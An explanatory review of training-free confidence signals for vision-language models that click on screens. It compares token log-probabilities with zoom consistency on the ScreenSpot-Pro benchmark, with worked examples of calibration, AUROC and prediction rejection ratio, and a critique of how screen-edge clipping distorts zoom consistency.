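# Training-free confidence signals for vision-language models: internal consistency compared with token log-probabilities

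## What is a confidence signal, and how is it judged?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, charts and medical scans, and to operate computers. To operate a computer, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "click Save", and writes the coordinates of a point on the screen. Researchers call this task graphical user interface (GUI) grounding.

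Models often pick the wrong point to click, and some wrong clicks can't be undone. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the examples of sending a payment and deleting a file. The output doesn't show whether a click is wrong, because every click is just a pair of numbers.

A confidence signal is a number assigned to one of a model's outputs, and it should be higher when that output is more likely to be correct. A program that controls a computer can then carry out clicks with high confidence scores and ask its user about the rest. Many of these signals are training-free, meaning they use a finished model without fitting any further parameters. Most are based on either the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer or the consistency between several of its outputs. Published comparisons differ on which works better.

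### How a model writes an answer

Vision-language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) puts the vocabulary size at hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. Models produce both text answers, such as "2 inches", and click coordinates this way. Many grounding models write coordinates digit by digit, so a horizontal position of 502 is written as 5, then 0, then 2, each with its own probability.

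Two common ways to pick the token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives 0.6 to one digit and 0.4 to another, greedy decoding always writes the first, while sampling writes the second in about four runs out of ten. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 2 narrows this split to about 0.55 and 0.45, and a temperature of 0.5 widens it to about 0.69 and 0.31.

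A model that decodes greedily gives the same click every time it runs on the same screenshot, even when two candidates for a digit were almost equally likely. A confidence signal based on disagreement between runs therefore requires sampling.

### Scores built from token probabilities

Take an answer of two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The sequence probability is their product:

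0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability. Programs usually add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product of many small numbers quickly becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the natural logarithms are −0.105 and −0.511. Their sum, −0.616, is the logarithm of 0.54, the product of the two probabilities.

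Multiplication penalises long answers. Three tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.73 and six tokens at 0.9 give 0.53, although the model was equally sure of every token in both. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the L tokens of the answer and then undo the logarithm:

length-normalised probability = exp[(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the two-token answer it is the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73. Welch and colleagues use its inverse, perplexity, which is 1.36 here. A lower perplexity means more confidence.

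Both of these scores look only at the tokens that the model wrote. They leave out what happened to the rest of the probability. At the second position the remaining 0.4 might all sit on one rival token, or it might be spread thinly over many. Token entropy captures the difference. It sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.6 and one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If four other tokens have 0.1 each instead, the entropy rises to 1.23. An entropy of zero means the model gave one token all the probability. To score a whole answer, researchers average the entropy over its positions.

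The 0.54 is the probability that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, would write exactly those two tokens. Neither it nor any of the other numbers is the probability that the answer is right. A model may put most of its probability on one length but split it among "2 inches", "two inches" and "2 in", so that each string gets a low probability. A model can also give its next token a probability close to 1 and be wrong about the picture.

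### What the different signals need

Token scores are only one family. The families differ in what a user must have in order to compute them:

- Token probabilities and entropy need access to the model's probabilities, and no extra run.
- Sample agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, needs several sampled runs. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Spatial dispersion, the equivalent for clicks, measures how far apart the repeated points lie.
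- Zoom consistency, the distance between a second prediction on a zoomed crop and the centre of that crop, needs a system that already predicts twice.
- Self-reported confidence needs a further question to the model ("Is the above answer correct?") and usually the probability of "yes" as against "no".
- Measures of how much the answer depends on the image generally need another run with the image changed or removed, and often the probabilities as well.
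- Attention maps and hidden states need access to the model's internal states.
- Trained probes and fitted thresholds need labelled data, that is, examples with known right answers. A probe is therefore not training-free.

Some signals belong to more than one category. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to zoom into a screenshot by adding the average overlap of several sampled boxes to the average confidence of their tokens, so it needs both repeated runs and token probabilities. Users of a service that returns only text can't compute token scores or signals based on internal states, but they can still count matching answers or measure the distance between clicks.

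Confidence signals also vary widely in how much computation they need. In the comparison by Li, Wu and Meng, token scores required no computation beyond the run that produced the click, while the sampling methods generated ten more clicks to judge the original.

### Ranking is not calibration

A confidence signal should rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Calibration is a separate goal, and means that the signal's values match how often outputs are correct. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

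The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the outputs into bins (usually ten) by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. Levine and colleagues applied it to CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions and doesn't write text. The error ranged from about 3% to 27% across versions, and fitting one number on labelled examples brought the worst case below 3%.

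A signal can be well calibrated but poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or the reverse. If a model is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its signal is useless for deciding which answers to check. Li, Wu and Meng found the reverse in MAI-UI-8B, an open model for operating computers, when they averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each of its responses. On a hard set of professional screenshots, the average confidence was 0.939, while the model hit the target only 49.4% of the time. The score was far too high as a probability, but it still ranked right clicks above wrong ones well more often than chance.

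The same score looked almost perfectly calibrated on an easier set, with a confidence of 0.952 and an accuracy of 94.5%. Good calibration on easy material can be misleading, however, because confidence barely differed between the two sets while accuracy was nearly twice as high on the easier one.

A program that must either click or ask first needs a confidence score that ranks right outputs above wrong ones. The program accepts outputs whose score reaches a threshold and abstains on the rest, so if right and wrong outputs are thoroughly mixed in the ranking, no threshold can separate them. Even with a good ranking, choosing a threshold for a stated error rate takes labelled data.

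### Measuring a ranking

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose a model produces five outputs. Three are correct, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each correct output with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct output has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

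An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random scores achieve. A value below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones. For example, when Li, Wu and Meng had EvoCUA-8B, another open model for operating computers, rate its own clicks from 1 to 10, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.395. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if all the (positive) scores are halved or squared, and therefore it does not measure calibration.

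AUROC does not show directly what a user gains by discarding doubtful outputs. The accuracy-rejection curve does. Sort the outputs by confidence, remove the least confident one at a time, and plot the accuracy of those that remain. For the five outputs above, the curve looks like this:

| Outputs rejected | Accuracy with this score | With a perfect ranking | With random rejection, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
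| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The dip at two rejections occurs because the correct output with a score of 0.4 is rejected before the wrong one with a score of 0.6.

Some researchers report the area under this curve, but it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the signal, so a low area may just reflect a weak model. In the tests by Li, Wu and Meng, even a perfect ranking would have produced an area of 0.879 for EvoCUA-8B and only 0.592 for UGround-V1-7B, a less accurate model.

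The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, removes most of that effect. It divides the area between the signal's curve and the random line by the area between the perfect curve and the random line. Welch and colleagues plot error rates instead of accuracies, which flips the curves but doesn't change the ratio. In the table, the signal's gains over random rejection add up to about 102 percentage points across the five rows, and the perfect ranking's gains add up to 135, so the PRR is about 0.75. Random scores have a PRR of 0, a perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, and a signal that ranks worse than chance has a negative PRR. A PRR of 0.5 is therefore a respectable result, unlike an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

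### Converting correlations

Many papers instead report a Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the confidence scores with that of labels marking each answer right or wrong. These correlations tend to look very small, partly because the labels have only two values.

Let A be the AUROC and p the model's accuracy. Among n outputs, the average rank of the correct ones exceeds that of the wrong ones by n(2A − 1)/2. The standard deviation of the ranks is close to n/√12, and that of the right/wrong label is √(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives

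ρ = (2A − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

The formula holds for large samples with few tied scores. It is only approximate for a signal like sample agreement over ten runs, where many outputs have the same score.

Even with a perfect ranking (A = 1), the correlation stays below 1 because the label has only two values while the ranking is continuous. The maximum is about 0.87 at 50% accuracy, 0.69 at 80%, and 0.38 at 95%. So a correlation of 0.3 may be mediocre for a model that is right half the time but very good for one that is nearly always right.

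Published figures fit the formula. *Zoom Consistency* (Kim and Chelikavada, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.600 for a model with 80.1% accuracy, for which the formula gives a correlation of magnitude 0.138. The reported correlation is -0.139, which is negative because a lower score means more confidence.

The same ranking can also look stronger or weaker depending on the measure. Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open general-purpose model, on naming cat and dog breeds. When the model answered without written reasoning, its sequence probability had a Spearman correlation with correctness of 0.404 and a PRR of 0.710. At the model's accuracy of 79.3%, that correlation implies an AUROC of about 0.79. No fixed formula links PRR to the other two measures, because PRR gives more weight to errors among the most confident outputs.

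### ScreenSpot-Pro

Much of the evidence about clicks comes from one benchmark, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 professional desktop applications, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screens during their ordinary work where possible, wrote the instructions and drew a box around each target. At least two annotators then reviewed every task to make sure it had only one correct target.

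A click is correct if it falls inside the box, and wrong otherwise. When a model outputs a box of its own, the centre of that box counts as the click. All misses score the same, however far they are from the box.

ScreenSpot-Pro is hard because its targets are small. They cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot benchmark. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, 0.07% is a square about 38 pixels wide, and most of the screenshots are larger than 1920 by 1080. About 63% of the targets have a text label, and the rest are icons without text. The official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* uses greedy decoding and averages over all tasks, so applications with more tasks have more influence on the score.

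The best model in the original paper's first tests scored 18.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 lists 92.7% for that model without tools, and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence studies mostly use smaller open models, such as the two above that scored 49.4% and 80.1%, which make plenty of mistakes to test a signal on. A model that scores 92.7% makes only about 115 wrong clicks in the whole benchmark. Its AUROC would depend on those 115 errors, and even a perfect signal would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.45.

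## How can two successive predictions reveal an error?

Targets on professional screens are small, so many systems run the model twice for each click. The first run uses the whole screenshot to predict a rough position. The software then crops and enlarges the area around that position, and the model runs again on the crop to predict the final click. Measuring the distance between the two predictions takes almost no computation, and a large distance might mean the click is wrong.

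### The zoom pipeline

Kim and Chelikavada describe the common two-step version. Positions run from 0 to 1000 both across and down the screen, whatever its shape.

1. The model receives the full screenshot and the instruction, and predicts a point p₁.
2. The software cuts out a rectangle centred on p₁ and enlarges it to full size. The sides of this crop are a fraction r of the screen's sides (0.5 in their experiments).
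3. The model receives the enlarged crop with the same instruction, and predicts a point p₂. Positions in the crop also run from 0 to 1000, so its centre is m = (500, 500).
4. The software converts p₂ back to screen coordinates:

final click = p₁ + r(p₂ − m)

Enlargement helps because these models divide an image into patches and turn the patches into visual tokens. In the Qwen3-VL models, one visual token covers a square 32 pixels wide. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaGround* that accuracy rises steeply until a target spans about three tokens, and much more slowly after that. A 24-pixel icon spans 0.75 of a token at the screenshot's own resolution, and 1.5 tokens when a crop is enlarged to twice its width and height. Enlargement probably isn't the whole explanation, since when they enlarged a crop they had already made, it added only 2.6 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro.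 Cropping also removes most of the clutter.

The full procedure improves scores far more. In *Zoom in, Click out*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used ZoomClick, a training-free method that zooms in several times, to raise Qwen3-VL-32B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.0% to 72.1%. In *GroundCascade*, Phoulady and Phoulady (2026) used a single zoom to raise the score of Indeed-UI-32B, an open model made for GUI grounding, from 73.7% to 82.7%.

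Most pipelines use the first prediction only to position the crop, then discard it. Jiang and colleagues found that passing it to the next round as a hint lowered the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The model scored 54.1% when each round started afresh, 51.0% when the previous click was marked with a red cross, and 19.0% when the previous image was supplied along with the click. They suggest that the hints anchor the model to its earlier mistakes.

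### Zoom consistency and the first error

Kim and Chelikavada's zoom consistency, c, is the distance between the second prediction and the centre of the crop:

c = ‖p₂ − m‖ = √((x₂ − 500)² + (y₂ − 500)²)

It ranges from 0 to about 707. An accurate first click puts the target at the centre of the crop, so the second prediction should land there too. If the first click was inaccurate, the target is away from the centre, and the second prediction has to move to reach it.

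Kim and Chelikavada prove an exact version of this under two assumptions: the crop contains the target, and the second prediction hits it perfectly. Let t be the target's position and e₁ = p₁ − t the error of the first click. A point q on the screen appears in the crop at (q − p₁)/r + m. The second prediction is therefore

p₂ = (t − p₁)/r + m = m − e₁/r

Subtracting m and taking the length gives

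c = ‖e₁‖ / r

Suppose r = 0.5, the target is at (600, 400) and the first click lands at (630, 360). The click is 30 units too far right and 40 units too high, so it misses by 50 units in a straight line. The crop covers 380 to 880 horizontally and 110 to 610 vertically, and the target appears in it at (440, 580). That point is 60 units left of the crop's centre and 80 below it, so c = 100, which equals the error divided by r (50/0.5). On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, the first click's error of 30 units horizontally and 40 vertically is about 115 and 86 pixels.

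### The proof concerns the discarded click

A user wants to know whether the final click is right, and the formula gives the error of the first one. Under the same two assumptions the final click is p₁ + r(p₂ − m) = p₁ − e₁ = t. It always hits the target, however bad the first click was. In the example above, c is 100 and the final click is perfect. No signal can separate right clicks from wrong ones if there are no wrong ones, so any link between c and correctness must come from cases in which an assumption fails. (Kim and Chelikavada did measure a link, though a weak one.)

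Adding an error e₂ to the second prediction makes the problem clearer. The prediction becomes p₂ = m − e₁/r + e₂, and the two quantities of interest are

final click = t + r·e₂

c = ‖e₂ − e₁/r‖

As long as the target is in the crop, only e₂ determines whether the final click is correct, but c depends on both errors. The first error can help predict correctness only if large first errors tend to occur with large second errors. They plausibly do, because a tiny icon or a vague instruction makes both predictions harder.

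Phoulady and Phoulady's results for Indeed-UI-32B show how much room this leaves for a signal. From the accuracies of its two predictions and their counts of clicks that zooming repaired or spoiled, one can work out all four combinations for the 1,581 tasks:

| | Final click right | Final click wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First click right | 1,123 | 42 |
| First click wrong | 184 | 232 |

In 226 tasks, exactly one of the two clicks was right. The final click was the right one in 184 of them (81%), close to the model's overall accuracy of 83%. A large distance caused by such a change is therefore very weak evidence about whether the final answer is right, because the final click has usually corrected a wrong first one.

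Both clicks were right in 1,123 tasks and wrong in 232. Two right clicks must be close together because they are inside the same small target, but two wrong clicks can be anywhere, and a large distance between them reveals the error. However, in 113 of the 232 tasks with two wrong clicks, or nearly half, the clicks differed by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, so distance alone would not distinguish them from two right clicks.

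Jiang and colleagues report a much more encouraging figure. They measured the distance between clicks in successive zoom rounds and used a threshold of 50.7 pixels to separate pairs in which both clicks were right from pairs in which only one was. This classified 91.8% of pairs correctly. The average distance was 8.2 pixels when both clicks were right and 207.0 when only one was. The figure needs care because the comparison leaves out pairs in which both clicks were wrong, and its "error pairs" include those in which the second click corrected the first as well as those in which it replaced a right click with a wrong one. It therefore measures whether refinement is stable, not whether the last click is right.

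### When the target is outside the crop

With r = 0.5, the crop misses the target if the first click is off by more than 250 units horizontally or vertically. The final click is then almost certain to be wrong, because the second run can only choose a point inside the crop. But c can still take any value. For example, if something similar to the target is near the centre, the model may click on it, giving a c close to zero.

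In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether GUI-Cursor-7B, a model they had trained for GUI grounding, could tell when a crop was missing the target. The model's crops left out the target in about 10.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro tasks. They showed the model each crop and asked whether the target was in it. The model correctly answered "no" for 31% of the crops without the target, but also wrongly answered "no" for 20% of the crops that contained it. Out of 1,000 crops, that makes about 32 correct "no" answers and 179 wrong ones, so only 15% of the "no" answers would be right.

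### When the second prediction is wrong

In most errors with a small distance between the two clicks, the model had an enlarged view of the whole target but still clicked elsewhere. Phoulady and Phoulady found 117 wrong final clicks within 1% of the first click on both axes. The crop contained the entire target in 72 of these cases, missed it completely in 43, and cut through it in two.

Instructions that depend on order or relative position are one source of such mistakes. Jiang and colleagues give the examples "Unpin the first mail entry" and "View oldest logs", where the screen shows several nearly identical items. They observed that the model tends to pick the most prominent or most central one. This is a particular problem for zoom consistency because the crop is centred on the first click. If that click is wrong, the wrong item is now in the centre, and if the model chooses it again,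 c is small.

Errors in the second prediction can also make c large when the first was correct. *MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) ran GTA1-7B, another grounding model, on ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots with and without an added 28-pixel border. The border contains no information about the task, but it moved the predicted clicks by 193 pixels on average. Clicks went from right to wrong on 7.3% of tasks and from wrong to right on 7.8%. A zoomed crop alters the image far more than a thin border does, so this instability probably accounts for some of the distance between the two predictions.

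However, the instability is partly systematic. Zhang and colleagues found that it grows with the screenshot's resolution and is worse for small targets, the conditions in which models make most of their mistakes. The instability may be part of the reason that distance predicts correctness.

### Clipping at the edge of the screen

A crop centred on a click near the edge of the screen would extend past the edge. Kim and Chelikavada's pipeline clips it, dropping the part outside the screen and stretching the rest to full size, so the first click is no longer at the centre of the crop. They say their formula fails in this case, but they don't calculate the size of the effect. The calculation below uses their set-up but is not taken from their paper.

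With r = 0.5, the crop should extend 250 units from the first click in every direction. The edge of the screen clips it unless both coordinates of the click lie between 250 and 750, a region that covers a quarter of the screen.

Take a target at (100, 100) and a first click exactly on it. The crop should run from −150 to 350 on each axis, but only 0 to 350 exists. After stretching, the target appears at 100 × 1000/350, or about 286, on each axis. That is 214 units from the centre, so if the second prediction is also perfect,

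c = √(214² + 214²) ≈ 303

Both predictions were perfect, and the pipeline maps the second one back to exactly (100, 100). Without clipping, a c of 303 would mean the first click had missed by about 152 units. The effect is stronger along the top of the screen, where many programs have their menus. Two perfect predictions at (500, 20) give a c of 426, higher than the 400 for a first click that missed by 200 units in the middle of the screen.

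Other ways of handling the edge don't solve the problem. In ZoomClick, Jiang and colleagues compared clipping with shifting the crop back inside the screen at its full size and with shrinking it until it fits around the first click. The table shows the accuracy they measured for Qwen3-VL-32B and the value of c that each method would give for the perfect predictions at (100, 100).

| Edge handling | Crop on each axis | Calculated c | Measured accuracy |
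|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0 to 350 | 303 | 69.6% |
| Shift | 0 to 500 | 424 | 72.1% |
| Shrink | 0 to 200 | 0 | 63.6% |

Shrinking the crop keeps the first click at the centre, but this was the least accurate method because crops near the edge become tiny and lose context. Shifting the crop was the most accurate method for this model, but it distorts c the most.

Published counts suggest that clipping affects many real clicks. In Kim and Chelikavada's test of KV-Ground-8B, 71% of outputs had a c of at least 30. Without clipping, that would mean the zoom moved the click by at least 15 units, or 1.5% of the screen. Phoulady and Phoulady measured the movement directly for Indeed-UI-32B and found that only 25% of its clicks moved by more than 1% of the screen's width or height. Clipping would explain such a gap. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but their final accuracies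 on the benchmark are similar (80.1% and 82.7%).

The remedy is to measure the distance between the first and final clicks in screen coordinates, which is zero for the perfect predictions at (100, 100). Phoulady and Phoulady use a variant of this measure. They calculate the horizontal shift as a fraction of the screen's width and the vertical shift as a fraction of its height, then take the larger of the two.

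Kim and Chelikavada treat the shift and zoom consistency as interchangeable, stating that the shift equals r × c and so both rank outputs in the same order. This follows from the mapping in step 4, but only when the crop is unclipped. At (100, 100), r × c is about 152, but the real shift is 0. Phoulady and Phoulady point out that the two measures can differ in this way. Using the shift removes only the edge effect. Their 117 wrong clicks with a small distance were errors by this measure too.

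### When the signal is free

Kim and Chelikavada call zoom consistency free because a pipeline that zooms has already made both predictions. A system that predicts only once would have to run the model again to get the signal. In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that zooming with a 4-billion-parameter model took 1.56 to 1.94 times as long as a single prediction and needed 1.57 to 1.75 times as much computation.

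InnerZoom gets most of the benefit of zooming from a single run but, unlike ZoomClick, requires training. It uses the fact that a model's middle layers often respond strongly to the right part of the screenshot even when the click is wrong. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the five regions with the strongest response included the target in 93.5% of ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, but the model clicked on it in only 53.1%. InnerZoom picks out the strongest regions midway through the run, retrieves detailed visual features for them and feeds these into the later layers that produce the coordinates.

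InnerZoom scored 66.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, below the 67.3% of a two-step pipeline with the same base model and training data. It beat that pipeline on three other tests and took only 1.18 to 1.27 times as long as an ordinary single prediction. However, it produces no second prediction, so there is no distance between predictions to measure.

*Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* describes another way to avoid the second run, which is to penalise a model during training when its predictions on a full screenshot and on zoomed crops of it disagree. The trained model predicts only once, and the training raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score by 3.8 points. Someone could still run such a model twice, but a small distance between its predictions might then be weaker evidence that they are correct, because the training rewards agreement between the two views.

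## How well does zoom consistency predict a correct click?

Zoom consistency predicted correct clicks only a little better than chance in the experiment that introduced it. Kim and Chelikavada ran two models on all 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks and compared c with whether the final click was right. Results were clearly better in a later study of a closely related distance, and the way the first pipeline clips its crops may explain part of the difference.

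### A weak correlation

The two models were KV-Ground-8B, a model specialized for grounding, and Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model. Kim and Chelikavada compressed Qwen to 4 bits per weight so that both models would fit on one GPU. Both ran the two-step pipeline with r = 0.5 and greedy decoding. KV-Ground hit the target in 80.1% of tasks and Qwen in 60.9%.

The software could not read any coordinates in Qwen's output for 484 tasks, so Qwen's c covers only the other 1,097. Kim and Chelikavada also scored KV-Ground on those 1,097 tasks alone.

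| Model | Tasks | AUROC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Ground-8B | 1,581 | 0.600 | −0.139 |
| KV-Ground-8B | 1,097 | 0.599 | −0.123 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,097 | 0.588 | −0.109 |

The correlations look like a second piece of evidence, but they are the same finding in other units. The conversion formula already accounted for the first row. In the second row KV-Ground's accuracy is about 85%, because the tasks Qwen could answer are easier, and the formula gives

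(2 × 0.599 − 1) × √(3 × 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.122

The ranking is as good as in the first row, but the correlation is smaller because accuracy is higher. If every unreadable output counts as a miss, all 962 of Qwen's correct clicks are among the 1,097 tasks. Its accuracy on those tasks is then about 88%, and the predicted correlation is 0.100, close to the reported 0.109.

Kim and Chelikavada report p < 10⁻⁶ for KV-Ground, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't make the signal strong. With 1,581 tasks, even a correlation of 0.05 in magnitude would pass the usual 5% significance test, and at KV-Ground's accuracy that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54. A perfect signal would have a correlation of 0.69 in magnitude here, five times the measured one. When they split the tasks into random halves, the correlation was −0.118 in one and −0.161 in the other,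 so the estimate is also fairly noisy.

### What a threshold would buy

Kim and Chelikavada reported the accuracies below for KV-Ground. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show the result if a program accepts every click up to and including the range in that row.

| c | Clicks | Accuracy in this range | Clicks accepted | Error rate among accepted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 464 | 87.1% | 29% | 12.9% |
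| 30 to 80 | 101 | 85.1% | 36% | 13.3% |
| 80 to 150 | 106 | 76.4% | 42% | 14.9% |
| 150 to 250 | 173 | 79.8% | 53% | 16.0% |
| 250 or more | 737 | 75.6% | 100% | 19.9% |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as c grows. The rise from 76.4% to 79.8% is probably noise, since it is well within what chance would produce in groups of this size. Still, there is little trend above 80. In practice, c sorts clicks into two groups. Those with c below 80 were right 86.7% of the time, and the rest 76.4% of the time.

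A cautious program might accept only clicks with a c below 30. This would keep 29% of the clicks and lower the error rate from 19.9% to 12.9%. The program would have to ask its user about the other 1,117 clicks, 862 of which were correct. Those questions would catch 255 of the 315 wrong clicks, compared with about 223 if the program asked about 1,117 clicks at random.

Kim and Chelikavada suggest that agents could use c to flag doubtful clicks before an irreversible action. They concede that c isn't enough on its own for high-precision decisions, and these counts support that.

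### Right clicks or easy tasks?

Kim and Chelikavada also sorted the tasks by which of the two models got them right, and averaged KV-Ground's c in each group.

| Which model was right | Tasks | Mean c | Median c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 883 | 197 | 144 |
| Only KV-Ground | 383 | 292 | 334 |
| Only Qwen | 79 | 294 | 301 |
| Neither | 236 | 290 | 324 |

They take the low value in the first row as the reason the signal works. The second row is more troubling, because when KV-Ground was right and Qwen wasn't, KV-Ground's c was as high as when KV-Ground was wrong. KV-Ground's right clicks have a lower average c than its wrong ones (226 against 291) only because of the tasks that both models solved. On the tasks that Qwen failed, the average barely differs between KV-Ground's right and wrong clicks. So a low c seems to indicate an easy task, and easy tasks tend to get right clicks.

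KV-Ground was right on 69% (about 334) of the 484 tasks where Qwen's output was unreadable. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, these make up most of the 383 tasks in the second row, and Qwen failed them by giving no usable answer rather than by clicking in the wrong place.

These failures were more common in computer-aided design (CAD) software, affecting 69% of CAD tasks and about 23% of the rest. Kim and Chelikavada acknowledge that Qwen's result therefore comes from an easier subset, and that the signal may be weaker on the full benchmark.

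The failures also undermine their reading of the results by type of software. Qwen had a lower c than KV-Ground in only 13.4% of CAD tasks, compared with 35% to 47% in the other categories. They attribute this to the specialist's familiarity with CAD, which their text calls its most accurate category. Their own table puts KV-Ground's CAD accuracy at 79.3%, fourth of six, well behind the 90.0% for office software. A duller explanation is that Qwen can't have the lower c when it has no readable answer. Only 31% of CAD tasks had one, and if the 13.4% all fall within that 31%, Qwen had the lower c in about 43% of them. (The same correction would raise the other categories too, but most of them by less.)

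The correlation is negative on all three operating systems, at −0.115 on macOS (604 tasks), −0.114 on Windows (927) and −0.152 on Linux (50). With so few Linux tasks, the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.1, and the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists a single Ubuntu desktop as the source of all 50. The macOS and Windows correlations are both weaker than the −0.139 for the whole benchmark, so some of the overall correlation probably comes from differences between platforms, which don't help tell a right click from a wrong one on the same computer.

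### Too many large distances

Nearly half of KV-Ground's clicks, 737 of 1,581, have a c of 250 or more. Without clipping, a c that large would mean that the second prediction moved the click by at least 125 units on the 1000-unit screen. However, 557 of these 737 clicks were correct.

The tasks that both models solved also look odd. Half of them have a c above 144, which without clipping would mean that the click moved by more than 72 units. The average target has the area of a square about 26 units wide. A grounding specialist's first click is unlikely to have been off by almost three times that width on half of the easiest tasks.

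Clipping at the edge of the screen would explain this without any large errors. By the geometry of the clipped crop, two perfect predictions within about 8% of any edge, where many menus and toolbars are, give a c of at least 250. Kim and Chelikavada don't count the clipped crops or repeat the analysis without them, so it's unclear how much of the 0.600 comes from disagreement between the two predictions and how much from the target's position on the screen.

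### A related distance does better

The closest study to a replication is by Phoulady and Phoulady, who measured the shift between the first and final clicks in screen coordinates, where clipping distorts the measurement much less. The shift had an AUROC of 0.718 on the same 1,581 tasks with Indeed-UI-32B. At that model's accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, twice the size of Kim and Chelikavada's.

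Their system consults a second model whenever the shift is more than 1% of the screen's width or height. They tested the rule on two further desktop benchmarks as well, with Qwen3.6-27B making both predictions. From their counts, one can work out how often the final click was wrong on either side of the threshold:

| Benchmark | Clicks that moved 1% or less | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
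|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,191 of 1,581 (75%) | 9.8% | 40.3% |
| OSWorld-G-Refined | 413 of 510 (81%) | 7.0% | 43.3% |
| UI-Vision | 3,751 of 5,479 (68%) | 16.6% | 60.1% |

The shift in the click is a far more useful signal than c. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accepting only clicks that moved by 1% or less keeps 75% of all clicks and lowers the error rate from 17.3% to 9.8%. Accepting only clicks with c below 30 keeps 29%, and 12.9% of those are wrong. Even among the 390 clicks that moved by more than 1%, the size of the shift ranks correct clicks above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.655.

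The main improvement is fewer false alarms. The 1% rule flags 18% of Indeed-UI-32B's correct clicks, while a threshold of 30 for c flags 68% of KV-Ground's. Measuring how much of this difference is due to clipping would require computing both distances from the same predictions, which neither paper does.

The shift still misses the 117 wrong clicks that were close to the first click, which make up 43% of the model's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro. Phoulady and Phoulady raised the AUROC to 0.807 by measuring the distance between Indeed-UI-32B's final click and the first click of a smaller model, Indeed-UI-8B, though this requires running the second model. Two models are presumably less likely to make the same mistake than one model run twice.

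Other recent systems check their zooms without using distance. In AdaGround, Wang and colleagues use a yes/no question to decide whether to keep the second prediction. *GUI-Lens* (2026) describes a system that verifies each crop before using it as the next view.

How much these results matter depends on whether people keep zooming, as they do with specialised models. Phoulady and Phoulady's system led the official ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard in early November 2026 with 85.33%, ahead of a zooming version of Indeed-UI-32B at 82.73%. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 76.6% for a 27-billion-parameter model without zooming and 81.5% with it, so KV-Ground's 80.1% is still respectable. But GPT-6 Astra beats all of these without tools, and so does Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for which OpenAI lists 87.3%. Models this good may not need a second prediction for accuracy, in which case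 calculating c would require an extra one.

### The missing log-probabilities

Kim and Chelikavada present zoom consistency as an alternative to log-probabilities, but they didn't measure how well log-probabilities predict correctness. This would have taken little extra work, because they ran open models on their own hardware and could have recorded the token probabilities. Without that measurement, we can't tell from their experiment whether c is better or worse than this obvious baseline, or whether using both would predict correctness better than log-probabilities alone.

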